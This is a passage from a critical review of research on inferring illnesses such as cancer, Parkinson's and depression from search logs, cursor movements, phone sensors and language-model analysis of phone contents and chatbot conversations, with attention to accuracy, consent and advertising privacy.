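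Both studies depend on people who reveal a diagnosis in their searches, and who may not be typical patients. In *Inferring individual attributes from search engine queries and auxiliary information*, Soldaini and Yom-Tov (2016) examined this problem for ovarian and cervical cancer. Among Bing users who had searched for the disease and for its symptoms or drugs, they found only 140 who said they had ovarian cancer and 41 who said they had cervical cancer. To find additional likely patients, they trained a model to select users who searched like these people, while keeping the number selected in each US state in line with the state's official cancer rate.

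The people who had announced a diagnosis searched more like one another than like the other likely patients. Soldaini and Yom-Tov concluded that these people do not represent patients well enough. However, the differences were small, and the comparison group was selected by the model and not made up of confirmed patients. Ernala and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem on Twitter, where a model trained on announced diagnoses failed on real patients. Nobody has run the equivalent test on the pancreatic and lung cancer models, because the search logs are anonymous.

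One way around the problem is to ask searchers about their symptoms. Yom-Tov (2018), in *Screening for cancer using a learning Internet advertising system*, showed Bing advertisements to people who searched for signs of breast, colon or lung cancer. Those who clicked could fill in a questionnaire based on British guidelines for urgent referral to a specialist. He then tried to predict the questionnaire results of 308 consenting people from their past searches. The AUC was only about 0.65 overall, with 0.74 for colon cancer, 0.56 for lung cancer and 0.50, no better than guessing, for breast cancer.

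This task was harder than the one in the earlier studies because everyone in the sample was already worried enough about cancer to search for it. The sample was also small, and a high score on the questionnaire means only that a person should see a doctor. Still, the gap between 0.95 and 0.56 for lung cancer suggests that the log studies would have reported weaker results if they had needed to distinguish people who were ill from people who were only worried.

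Yom-Tov then repeated the exercise on Google, without access to people's past searches. Advertisers can send Google's system a signal when someone who clicked on an advertisement buys the product, and the system learns to find similar people. Yom-Tov instead sent the signal when a consenting person's answers suggested cancer. At first almost no one who clicked triggered the signal, but in the last ten days of the four-week study about 11% did.

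The system may have partly learned who finishes questionnaires, because people who gave up or refused consent never triggered the signal. Even so, the experiment shows that an advertiser can use a search company's model to look for people who may be ill without seeing their queries.

### Hospital diagnoses

*Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy* (Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) compared women's Google searches with the diagnoses in their hospital records, rather than with guessed diagnoses. The researchers recruited women whose family doctors had referred them to a London hospital with suspected cancer. With each woman's consent, they obtained her search history for the two years before the referral and kept the queries that contained medical terms.

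Of the 235 women in the analysis, 61 (26%) had cancer, mostly ovarian, and the others had benign conditions. Using searches made at least 60 days before the referral, the model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC was 0.82 among the 153 women who had searched for at least one health condition. Using searches made at least 360 days before the referral, the AUC for the whole group was 0.64.

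The figure of 0.82 is probably optimistic. The researchers adjusted it upward to estimate what a larger sample would have given, since a model trained on fewer people tends to do worse. It is also the best result from many time windows, and they had no second group of patients to check it on.

The test was stricter than the earlier ones in one respect, because the women without cancer also had symptoms. But a quarter of the women in the group had cancer, a far higher share than in the public. One version of the model found 36% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 8% of the women without cancer, so about 61% of the women it flagged in this group would have cancer. Soldaini and Yom-Tov put the rate of ovarian cancer in the United States at about 12 per 100,000 women. If the model performed equally well there, it would correctly flag about four of every 100,000 women and wrongly flag about 8,000.

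That calculation assumes that healthy women would trigger as many false alarms as the hospital patients with benign conditions. Barcroft and colleagues found some support for this when they ran their model on the searches of 1.8 million British Bing users who probably did not have gynaecological cancer. The scores closely resembled those of the patients with benign conditions.

They also compare the model's AUC of 0.82 with those of established screening tests, 0.87 for cervical cancer and 0.88 for mammography. The model has not been through a trial in the general population, so search data are not ready for screening despite the similar AUC.

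Ovarian cancer screening also supports Gigerenzer's warning about survival rates. About 93% of women whose ovarian cancer is found early survive for at least five years, compared with 13% of those with advanced disease. Yet screening with ultrasound and a blood test did not reduce deaths in two large randomised trials. A model that uses search queries would need to reduce deaths in the same kind of trial.

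The searches seemed to add information beyond what the women told their doctors. A model that used only the women's answers to a symptom questionnaire had an AUC of 0.62, and the symptoms they reported did not match those they had searched for. Barcroft and colleagues suggest that searches also reflect diet and other habits, or that patients forget past symptoms. Some women may also have been searching on behalf of someone else.

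### Who shares a search history

Studies with confirmed diagnoses are still scarce. In *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues (2025) screened 2,499 articles and kept 40 that combined individuals' searches with other evidence of a diagnosis, 13 of them about cancer. They rejected 1,400 others mainly because nobody had confirmed the diagnosis. Experts they interviewed said it was difficult to get ethics approval, earn patients' trust and download the data.

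The London team approached 844 women, of whom 652 had a Google account and could take part. Of these, 392 agreed, but only 235 provided a usable search history. The most common obstacle was exporting the file from Google. Of the women included in the analysis, 26% had cancer, compared with 18% of those who agreed but were not included, so the final sample was not quite typical even of the women who had consented.

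Larger studies face the same difficulties. *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations* (Comtois, Smythe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recruit 1,000 American adults with suicidal thoughts to donate their searches through Takeout, Google's tool for exporting personal data. The study began with 15,120 sign-up records and ended with 485 participants. When people had to download the data alone, 77% of those who reached that step dropped out or could not do it. Staff then guided participants through the download on video calls. The team also identified 489 sign-ups as fraudulent, many from people outside the United States who may have wanted the payments of up to $240.

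The 485 people who remained were 30 years old on average, and 68% were women. A model trained on such a group might work less well for older men. Of those who completed enrolment, 72% donated their data again at the end of the year.

People are more willing to share in principle. *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection* (Derksen, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,390 British adults about research into cancer, heart disease or depression. Between 74 and 77% said they would share their internet data. The table shows how answers from those asked about cancer varied by type of data.

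| Type of data | Willing to share for cancer research |
|---|---|
| Internet data in general | 77% |
| Health app data | 73% |
| Search history | 68% |
| Location history | 59% |
| Online purchases | 52% |

These answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to hand over any data. The respondents also belonged to a paid online panel, and a third of them wrongly believed that searches in a browser's private mode would be included. The actual yield in London, 235 of 652 eligible women, is a better guide to what researchers can expect.

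Worries about privacy and misuse predicted refusal much more consistently than age, income or education. Women were less willing than men to share for depression research. Asian respondents were less willing to share for cancer research, but there were few of them, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Derksen and colleagues left neighbourhood deprivation out of the analysis. Of the 236 people who said "definitely not", 80% said nothing would make them more willing.

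Interviews in *Acceptability of Sharing Internet Browsing History for Cancer Research* (Gradwell, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026) help explain the reluctance. Half of the 20 participants had had cancer. Participants trusted universities and the National Health Service far more than companies, and one feared that insurers would use the data to raise premiums. Six used private browsing, in some cases to hide health searches. Others avoided looking up symptoms at all, and Gradwell and colleagues note that some people now ask ChatGPT instead of a search engine. Search histories can therefore lack the queries used to predict cancer.

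Several interviewees wanted a filter that would share only their health-related searches. This would keep their banking and family matters private, but it could make predictions less accurate. In Yom-Tov's first experiment, the most useful words for prediction included "pain" and "colon", but also "college", "boots" and "movie". He suspected that the non-medical words reflect a person's age or habits. If so, a company with someone's full search history can use information about their health that the filter would remove.

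In the survey, about a third of those asked about cancer research would not share their search history. People can refuse to take part in a donation study, but in the pancreatic and lung cancer studies, Microsoft researchers analysed searches the company already held from millions of Bing users without asking for their consent.

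## Parkinson's disease and depression predicted from how people use their devices

Some of the people Gradwell and colleagues interviewed avoided searching for symptoms, but this doesn't keep an illness private if a company can detect it from mouse movements. Parkinson's disease, a progressive brain disorder, causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, which are hard to hide when using a mouse. Depression can change how much someone sleeps, how far they travel and how often they pick up their phone. To hide these changes, they would have to return to their old routine or leave their phone at home.

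### Tremor in cursor movements

Parkinson's is hard to diagnose, and primary-care doctors who see patients about movement problems get the diagnosis right only about 80% of the time. In *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018) looked for the disease in 18 months of Bing logs from 31.3 million people in the United States who had searched for at least one of its symptoms. As in the cancer studies, the researchers had no medical records, so they identified 703 likely cases from first-person queries such as "just diagnosed with parkinsons" and treated everyone else as healthy.

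Their classifier used four groups of features:

- Movement: the cursor's speed and changes of direction, scrolling, and "tremors", defined as back-and-forth movements of up to 20 pixels.
- Repetition: repeated queries and repeated clicks on the same result, which may reflect memory problems.
- Symptoms: the share of queries that mentioned one, such as "hands shaking".
- Risk factors: age and gender, which Bing's software had inferred, and queries about head injuries, toxins or affected relatives.

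The AUC was 0.94. The table shows the published accuracy at four thresholds and the number of people each would flag.

| False-positive rate | Share of likely cases found | Likely cases found (of 703) | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 662 | 6,264,000 |
| 10% | 83.1% | 584 | 3,132,000 |
| 1% | 42.0% | 295 | 313,000 |
| 0.1% | 34.6% | 243 | 31,300 |

Even in the last row, the classifier flags more than 100 other people for every likely case. This makes it look worse than it is, because most patients never mention their diagnosis in a search. Parkinson's affects about 0.3% of the general population, according to *Detecting Parkinson's Disease from interactions with a search engine* (Allerhand, Youngmann and colleagues, 2018). At that rate, about 94,000 of the 31.3 million searchers would have it, and some of them are probably among the 31,300 apparent false alarms.

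The same estimate suggests that the classifier is less sensitive for patients who do not announce a diagnosis. If it had found 34.6% of all 94,000 patients, it would have flagged about 32,500 of them, but it flagged fewer than 31,600 people in total.

The classifier probably detects existing disease rather than forecasting it, as White and colleagues acknowledge. It also performs better with a longer record. The AUC was 0.86 with 12 months of data and 0.82 with six.

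In White and colleagues' model, repeated queries and cursor tremors carried more weight than queries that mentioned a symptom. With the highest weight set at 1, the top two features were the time between repeated queries (1.00) and the share of queries that were repeats (0.97). The number of cursor tremors (0.72) and their frequency (0.60) came next, ahead of the share of queries that mentioned a symptom (0.46) and an age of 50 to 85 (0.43).

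These weights do not show how accurate the classifier would be without cursor data. Stanford Magazine's *Your Computer May Know You Have Parkinson's. Shall It Tell You?* (2018) reported that the team could detect Parkinson's without cursor data but did better with it, and gave no figures for the difference. The published figures are for a narrower task, distinguishing 309 people with Parkinson's from 307 with essential tremor, another disorder that makes the hands shake. The AUC was 0.92, and it fell by 23% when the researchers removed the movement features, the largest drop for any feature group. Movement may matter more in this task than in general screening, because people with either disorder are likely to search for similar symptoms.

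The 2018 study did not check whether the small cursor movements were tremors. In *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, White and Horvitz (2019) examined 17 days of data from more than 19 million Bing users. They counted a tremor when the cursor moved up to 15 pixels in one direction and straight back, at least twice in a row and between 1 and 15 times a second. About 14% of users had at least one. Essential tremor, the most common kind, affects between 0.4 and 5.6% of people, so many of these movements probably had other causes, such as tiredness or being on a moving train.

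The cursor data did match other evidence of tremor. People who had searched for information about tremors showed tremors in their cursor movements about twice as often as chance would predict. For a more direct test, White and Horvitz paid 1,000 people to click on 25 small squares with a mouse and then asked whether their hands shook. They detected cursor tremors in 49 of the 67 people who said yes (73.1%) and in 32 of the 933 others (3.4%). Of the 81 people with a cursor tremor, about 60% reported a hand tremor.

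However, only two participants (0.2%) reported having Parkinson's. The experiment supports using a mouse to detect shaking hands, but it provides little evidence that mouse data can identify the cause. White and Horvitz think such data are unlikely to be enough for a diagnosis.

### Parkinson's screening of 1.5 million people

Allerhand and colleagues tried to detect Parkinson's from how people used the mouse and keyboard, regardless of what they searched for. They compared 281 Bing users who had typed phrases such as "I have Parkinson" with 163 who had typed phrases such as "My husband has Parkinson". Spouses make a good comparison group because they tend to be similar in age and income. But they are usually of the opposite sex, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell men from women.

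The researchers designed some features themselves, such as the number of shakes and the time before a person first moved the mouse or touched a key. Others came from a neural network trained to predict where the cursor would go next. With both kinds, the classifier had an AUC of 0.92. When 90% of the network's training data came from healthy users, its features gave an AUC of 0.56 instead of 0.81. The method therefore seems to need training data from plenty of known patients.

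In *A machine learning algorithm successfully screens for Parkinson's in web users* (2019), Youngmann, Allerhand and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the same two groups and then applied it to 1,490,987 Bing users over 40. It flagged 17,843 of them, or 1.2%. They estimated the positive predictive value at 25%, which means about 4,460 correct flags and 13,380 false ones. They also assumed that 0.75% of people in this age group have Parkinson's. That would be about 11,200 of the users, so the classifier would have missed more than half of them.

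Nobody examined the people the classifier flagged. The 25% was calculated from the assumed prevalence, a sensitivity of 45% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Both rates come from the training groups, where a 1% false-positive rate among the 163 spouses means only one or two people. The screening partly checks the false-positive rate, which cannot be much above 1.2% if the classifier flagged only 1.2% of users.

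The sensitivity is harder to trust because the 281 people in the training group said they had Parkinson's, and people who have not yet been diagnosed probably have milder signs. If the classifier found only 20% of the cases among the 1.5 million users, about one in eight of the people it flagged would have the disease.

Youngmann and colleagues looked for indirect confirmation in two other groups. The classifier flagged 64.4% of 804 people who had repeatedly searched for Parkinson's without saying whether they had it. It also flagged 5.3% of 1,064 people over 40 who had mentioned a possible early sign, such as loss of smell, or a sibling with the disease. Both shares are well above 1.2%, which suggests that the classifier detects something related to Parkinson's. Flagged people's scores also rose faster over time than other people's, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers used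 the same score to choose whom to flag.

The users had not asked for a diagnosis. Youngmann and colleagues wrote that informed consent did not apply because the data contained only anonymous identifiers, and they did not try to identify anyone. They called for ethical guidelines on unsolicited diagnosis that would protect people's right not to know. An early diagnosis could explain puzzling symptoms or help someone join a clinical trial, but at the time it could not slow the disease. Horvitz also worried about false alarms and asked in Stanford Magazine whether researchers knew enough to avoid sending "tens of thousands of people running to their doctor".

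*Remote Assessment of Parkinson Disease Using Deep Learning on Structured Mouse-Trace Data* (2026), a study from Hawaii, used a deliberate test instead of everyday browsing. Its 261 participants traced a straight line, a wave and a spiral with a mouse. The ground truth was self-reported: 73 said they had Parkinson's, 155 said they did not, and 33 suspected it but had no diagnosis. With only a pilot grant, the researchers could not obtain medical documents for every participant.

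The best model separated the first two groups with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 96%. The researchers also trained models using the 33 people with suspected Parkinson's as the only positive examples. The best of these found 60% of the people who reported having the disease, with a specificity of 97%.

Differences between the groups may have made the task easier. Of the participants with Parkinson's, 38% used a Mac, compared with 5% of those without it, and 67% were 60 or older, compared with 36%. The models used images of the traces drawn to the dimensions of each participant's screen, so they may have partly learned to recognise the computer. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases in a remote Parkinson's disease AI-powered assessment* investigates this kind of problem in a similar online test, in which mouse movements were also the most informative data.

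### Early results on depression

Depression has no sign as distinctive as a tremor, so researchers look for changes in routine, some of which show even in typing. Stanford Magazine describes a study by Microsoft and Stanford researchers that compared the typing and clicking speeds of 31,000 people with sleep data from their fitness bands. People who slept less than six hours on two consecutive nights typed and clicked more slowly for the next six days. Poor sleep is a common symptom of depression, but it has many other causes.

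Phones also record where people go, when they call and how often they turn on the screen. *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) followed 40 adults, recruited through Craigslist, who carried a phone with a tracking app for two weeks. They filled in the PHQ-9, the questionnaire used in several of the Facebook studies. A score of 5 or more, which indicates at least mild symptoms, counted as depression.

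The most successful measure was normalised entropy, which describes how evenly people divide their time among the places they visit:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

Here N is the number of places and pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. Someone who spends half their time at home and half at work scores 1, while someone who spends 80% at home and 20% at work scores about 0.72. People with more severe symptoms tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.58) and to use their phones more.

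Using normalised entropy alone, Saeb and colleagues identified which participants had depressive symptoms with 86.5% accuracy. But only 18 participants had enough location data for the analysis, nine with symptoms and nine without. Normalised entropy was also the best of eight location measures they tried separately, so luck may explain part of the result. The researchers called their findings very preliminary.

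The link between location and depression also appeared in another small group. Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, followed 48 students for ten weeks and found moderate correlations, from −0.43 to −0.46, between several location measures and depressive symptoms. Correlations of this size are too weak to identify individuals reliably.

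### Tests on new people

In a larger test, *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collected data from 497 students at one US university for ten weeks in each of four years, from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part more than once. Their phones recorded location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, but not text messages or typing, and Fitbits recorded steps and sleep. The ground truth came from questionnaires, again with a cut-off for at least mild symptoms.

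The researchers tested 18 methods of detecting depression, nine from earlier studies of phone data and nine designed to work across different datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.50 for random guessing. In the easier test, they trained each model on the first 80% of every student's data and tested it on the rest. In the harder test, they trained each model on three years of data and tested it on the fourth.

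| Method | Same students, later in the same year | A different year |
|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues' method | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Best method in the easier test | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Best method in the harder test | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The method that did best in the easier test did no better than guessing in the harder one. With a balanced accuracy of 0.55, a model would correctly classify about 110 of 200 students if half had symptoms, only 10 more than guessing would. Some students took part in several years, so the results for entirely new people might be even worse.

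Changes over time are part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues trained models on students' data from one year and tested them on data from the same students in another year, the best balanced accuracy was still only 0.57. In an extreme example of such a change, students' daily steps fell by nearly half after the 2020 pandemic lockdown, so a model that had learned to associate staying home with depression would have misclassified many of them.

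Models may also do better on the easier test by recognising people. Xu and colleagues showed that phone data are distinctive enough for this. After training on 50 days from each of 705 records, each covering one student in one year, a simple model matched a day's data to the correct record 46% of the time. A depression model can use the same distinctive habits to recognise a student who reported symptoms in earlier weeks and predict that the symptoms will continue, but this does not help it make predictions about someone new.

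*Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether location data can predict depression outside universities. The study used the same app and procedure for 57 students at one university and 5,262 users of a mood-tracking app across the United States. Location data predicted at least mild depression with an AUC of 0.82 among the students but only 0.57 among the app users. Demographic information alone did slightly better for the app users, at 0.59.

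Müller and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each group, so this result does not come from applying a model built for students to other people. The model for the app users had thousands of examples from its own population and still did little better than chance. They then split the app users into narrower groups, such as young women or people of similar age in cities. The average AUC was 0.52, and no group exceeded 0.65. Grouping people by similar movement patterns did not help, nor did using only people with more location records.

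Müller and colleagues suggest that students are easier to predict because they share a campus and its schedule, so a departure from the usual pattern is more informative. Among adults in general, someone who stays at home may be depressed, but may also be working there, looking after children or ill with flu. The figure for students is uncertain because it is based on 57 people and 170 location measures. When the researchers added demographics and step counts to that model, the AUC fell to 0.72, a sign of overfitting.

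The app users were not typical of the population either. About 60% were between 18 and 25, 69% were women, and all had chosen to track their mood. The comparison group may therefore have included many people with some symptoms of depression, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart.

### Recent studies and personal baselines

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have improved on the early ones in some respects. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* trained models on phone and smartwatch data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. The models predicted answers to 12 of 15 questions about the person's current mood, motivation or pleasure better than chance. This is good evidence that some of what the models learned applies to new people. But everyone in the study was depressed, so it does not show that the models could identify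 depressed people in the general population.

*Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that only 2% of studies of this kind tested their models on data from outside the study, and that the median study had about 60 participants. It also cites accuracies above 90% for detecting anxiety, which are hard to interpret without outside tests. Samples also remain narrow. In *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction*, the average age was 23, 78% of participants were women, and only 19% had clinically relevant symptoms.

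Some researchers have turned to personalised models because the same behaviour can mean different things for people with different habits. *PULSE* (2026) gives the example of walking 500 steps in a day. A model that has a record of someone's usual behaviour can look for departures from it. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression Severity*, a systematic review, found that personalised models predict well but need calibration for each person, while general models are easier to use widely but may be less accurate for any given user.

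Personalised models also need a stricter comparison than chance, because someone who was depressed last week will probably be depressed this week, and a model can seem accurate by repeating the person's earlier answers. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* compared models with a simple personal baseline over a year, always predicting forward in time. Phone and wearable data improved on the baseline for some participants but not others, and the gains were not enough to justify clinical use. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* found that phone data only modestly improved predictions based on people's initial symptom scores.

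A mood-tracking app can get the baseline these predictions need because it collects both its users' movements and their regular answers about how they feel. A company that buys only location records has no such answers, so it would have to rely on a general model like the one that reached an AUC of 0.57. The company could still act on the predictions, and Müller and colleagues urge policymakers to protect people from biased and unfair decisions based on their location data.

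## Language models that read the contents of a phone

Location records reveal little about a stranger's mood, but a phone also holds calendar entries, contacts and photos, some of which mention illness outright. Older methods could make little use of this mixture because they needed data in a regular form, such as word counts, and labelled examples for each illness. A general-purpose language model needs neither, so a company can give it an unsorted calendar, a contact list and some screenshots and ask what they suggest about the owner.

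Researchers who collect labelled examples for a classifier can also use them to measure how often it is wrong. A language model needs no such examples, so it will produce an answer about any illness, including ones for which nobody has tested it.

In an early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could guess personal attributes of real Reddit users from their comments. The best result was 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) lists the eight attributes tested on the 520 profiles: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. None concerned health. According to the survey, people can make the same inferences, only more slowly.

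Later systems needed less human guidance. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, which uses language models to profile Reddit users automatically. Of the attributes it inferred, 56.2% were sensitive personal information, and the rest were details that could help identify the user. Its reported accuracy ranged from 85% to 100%.

### The PRIVA-SEE experiment

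*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* extended this work from posts to phones. Sarah Radway of Harvard University and her colleagues built an app, PRIVA-SEE, to imitate what an advertising company could do with data that people let apps use. They paid 465 American adults $15 each to install it. The app worked in four steps:

- It asked for access to contacts, current location, photos, calendar and, on iPhones, reminders. Participants had to share some of each, including at least ten photos and 30 contacts.
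- It picked ten photos that seemed likely to be revealing, such as screenshots, favourites and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret".
- Two openly available Llama models, one for text and one for images, proposed inferences about sensitive subjects, including medical diagnoses, and gave a reason for each.
- A model then chose the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

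The analysis took less than three minutes on average. Participants then rated each inference and the reason for it.

Of the roughly 2,300 inferences, 8.5% concerned medical conditions, 2.6% mental health and 0.3% reproductive health. That is at most 265 health inferences, or a little more than one for every two participants. These shares don't show how many phones contained signs of illness, because inferences were limited to five per participant, and those about subjects such as location (24.7%) and finances (17.4%) could take the place of those about health.

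In one case, the model inferred that a participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and was taking the drug Concerta for it. The participant's calendar had a note about the drug's side effects and an event called "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". The participant rated the inference accurate.

Other health inferences also came from plainly medical clues. A contact at a "Rheumatoid Center" suggested that the owner or someone close to them had rheumatoid arthritis, and repeated calendar entries suggested that someone was taking Ozempic, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. Anyone who looked through the phone could have drawn the same conclusions, but a model can search up to 5,000 calendar entries in minutes, so a company could do this for millions of phones. Owners could in theory disguise such entries, but few expect an advertiser to read their calendar.

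### Inferences about relatives and friends

About 70% of the inferences were about the phone's owner, and another 24% were about "you or someone close to you". Roughly 10% concerned a family member or a relationship, and 2% a child. The categories overlap because one inference can refer to several people.

The model inferred that a participant's relative had cancer from oncology and cardiology appointments in a calendar. A contact called "Pediatric Medical Genetics" suggested a child with a genetic condition. A calendar entry for an ultrasound suggested that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant.

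Unlike the participants, these relatives had not agreed to take part. Even if the sister-in-law had kept every sign of pregnancy off her own phone, the model would still have found the entry. Phone permissions do not protect her, because an app needs consent only from the owner of the phone it runs on.

### How accurate the inferences were

| Participants' rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
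| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Radway and colleagues do not report accuracy for health inferences alone, but they do report it by type of clue. Participants rated 59.3% of inferences accurate when the model's reasoning mentioned calendar entries or reminders, compared with 53.9% for contacts and 52.9% for screenshots. Many of the published health examples rely on calendar entries, so health inferences may have been more accurate than average. However, the researchers chose mostly accurate inferences as examples, so the examples may not be typical.

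The ratings are also a lenient measure of accuracy. Participants know their own diagnoses, but "You or someone close to you has struggled with OCD" is true of many people, and few would dispute "You prioritize your mental health and well-being". The researchers could have given some participants inferences from a stranger's phone, without telling them, to measure how many seem accurate by chance. Huang and colleagues made a similar correction in *InferPriv*. Some ratings may instead be too low, since a participant could deny a true inference out of embarrassment.

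Even if the ratings are right, they show only how often the system's claims were correct. The researchers did not ask participants which illnesses they had, so the study can't show how many the system missed.

The participants were also atypical. About half of the eligible recruits never joined, possibly because they cared more about privacy, although those who did join had ordinary scores on a privacy questionnaire. Only 8.6% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22.9% of American adults. Older people tend to have more illnesses, so a more representative sample might have produced more health inferences.

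Radway and colleagues consider their accuracy a lower bound on what a large company could achieve, because they used general models without further training, limited computing power and only ten photos per person. Stronger models would probably avoid some of the errors, such as when PRIVA-SEE assumed that a participant in a doctor's office was at home. But a third of the inaccuracies were wrong guesses about income, often because the model assumed that people earned as much as their neighbours. A better model can't correct such a guess if the phone contains no other evidence of income. A company that wanted to check every user for the same illnesses would also have to make uncertain guesses that PRIVA-SEE could leave out.

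The comparison with data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it, is uneven for the same reason. Radway and colleagues cite research in which major brokers were right about people's gender and age group 24.4% of the time. The brokers had to answer a fixed question, and the researchers could count every wrong answer. PRIVA-SEE chose its own five statements for each person, and the participants decided whether they were accurate. It also had access to the phone. In a fair comparison, both would predict the same facts about the same people.

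### Willingness to share, before and after

Before and after using the app, participants rated on a five-point scale how comfortable they would be letting a social media app use each type of data. Comfort fell for all four types. The table shows how much the odds of a higher rating fell for a participant with average views of the inferences, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Type of data | Fall in the odds of a higher comfort rating |
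|---|---|
| Photos | 68% |
| Calendar | 56% |
| Location | 52% |
| Contacts | 40% |

Participants were already reluctant to share contacts, so their willingness had less room to fall. The figure for contacts is also doubtful. Its standard error is nearly 50 times smaller than the others, which suggests a problem with the statistical fit.

Estimates from Radway and colleagues clearly show that comfort fell more among people who found the inferences uncomfortable. The researchers also write that it fell most among those who found the inferences both uncomfortable and accurate, but for photos, calendar and location, the effect of accuracy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the inferences they rated accurate, compared with 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. When an accurate inference made someone uncomfortable, the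 usual reason was that the subject was private.

In an optional question at the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they would not. People answered immediately after an experiment about privacy, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers did not follow up to see what people did.

Still, the results suggest that people make permission decisions without knowing what an app could infer. Android does not require an app to explain a request when it makes one. Apple does, but sets few rules for the explanation, so developers can mention only the benefits. Radway and colleagues propose adding a warning to permission requests about what the app could infer. People asked to share their location, for instance, would read that the company can probably work out where they live and work.

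They make three further proposals. Phones could run their own models to flag sensitive new data, such as a photo of a medical bill, and suggest moving it to a hidden album. Phones could also record which photos or entries an app opens, whereas Apple's current log shows only that the app used the photo library. Model providers could ban the use of their models for invasive inferences.

The warnings would reach people at a useful moment but would not help relatives mentioned in someone else's calendar. A ban would be hard to enforce on openly available models like those in PRIVA-SEE, because companies can run them on their own computers. The app stores can't see what happens on those computers either, so they rely on developers to describe it truthfully.

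### Health information in chatbot conversations

A chatbot often needs fewer indirect clues because people tell it about their health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model found personal health information in 21.31% of the conversations.

That figure uses a broad definition of health information. The largest category, about 40% of the health conversations, consisted mainly of people giving their age, gender or job as background to a health or fitness question. Physical symptoms were the main subject in about 3.4% of all conversations. Stigmatised topics, such as mental health, reproductive health or drug use, were the main subject in 1.7%.

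ChatGPT can also save facts about a user as "memories" for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request, and 35% of the users had memories containing health information. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as health unless the user asks. The 35% is approximate because the researchers used another language model to label the memories, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time on average.

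Zaman and Hoque found that a similar share of memories, 95%, were unrequested. They argue that memory turns passing complaints into permanent traits, citing an entry about a "persistent dry cough", but they did not measure how often this happens. Memory does not appear to favour sensitive information in their totals. High-risk material made up about 3.6% of both conversations and memories, and symptoms accounted for 16% of health-related conversations but 4% of health-related memories.

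Dash and colleagues found that 84% of memories came directly from the user's own words or context. Inferring an illness that someone has not mentioned is harder, and neither study measured how accurately a model can do it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text. It adds that most privacy research on language models has examined deliberate attacks and leaks from the models and neglected the risks of ordinary conversations.

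### Advertising based on conversations

Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts and ads on its platforms. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could opt out only by avoiding the AI, and that the change would not apply in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

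Meta says it does not use conversations about health to show people ads. This covers a conversation about diabetes, but Meta does not explain whether it covers one about low-sugar recipes. A rule based on topics can miss health information inferred from conversations about other subjects, such as cooking.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The company said at launch, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that ads could not appear near topics such as "health, mental health or politics". Its later help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, excludes "personal health" instead, and allows some health companies to advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. In August, Southern reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) that the rules had changed four times since March.

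According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model interprets each chat and suggests ads that might suit it. If users leave personalisation and memory on, the system can also draw on past chats and memories. The ban on ads near health conversations controls where ads appear, but OpenAI's help page does not explain whether a memory about an illness could influence an ad in a later chat about something else. To apply the ban, the company has to identify which conversations concern someone's health.

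OpenAI says advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never the chats. This prevents an advertiser from reading about a user's illness, but a user who clicks an ad still arrives at the advertiser's website. Yom-Tov used Google's ads to look for people who might have cancer, but nobody has published a similar test of ChatGPT's ads.

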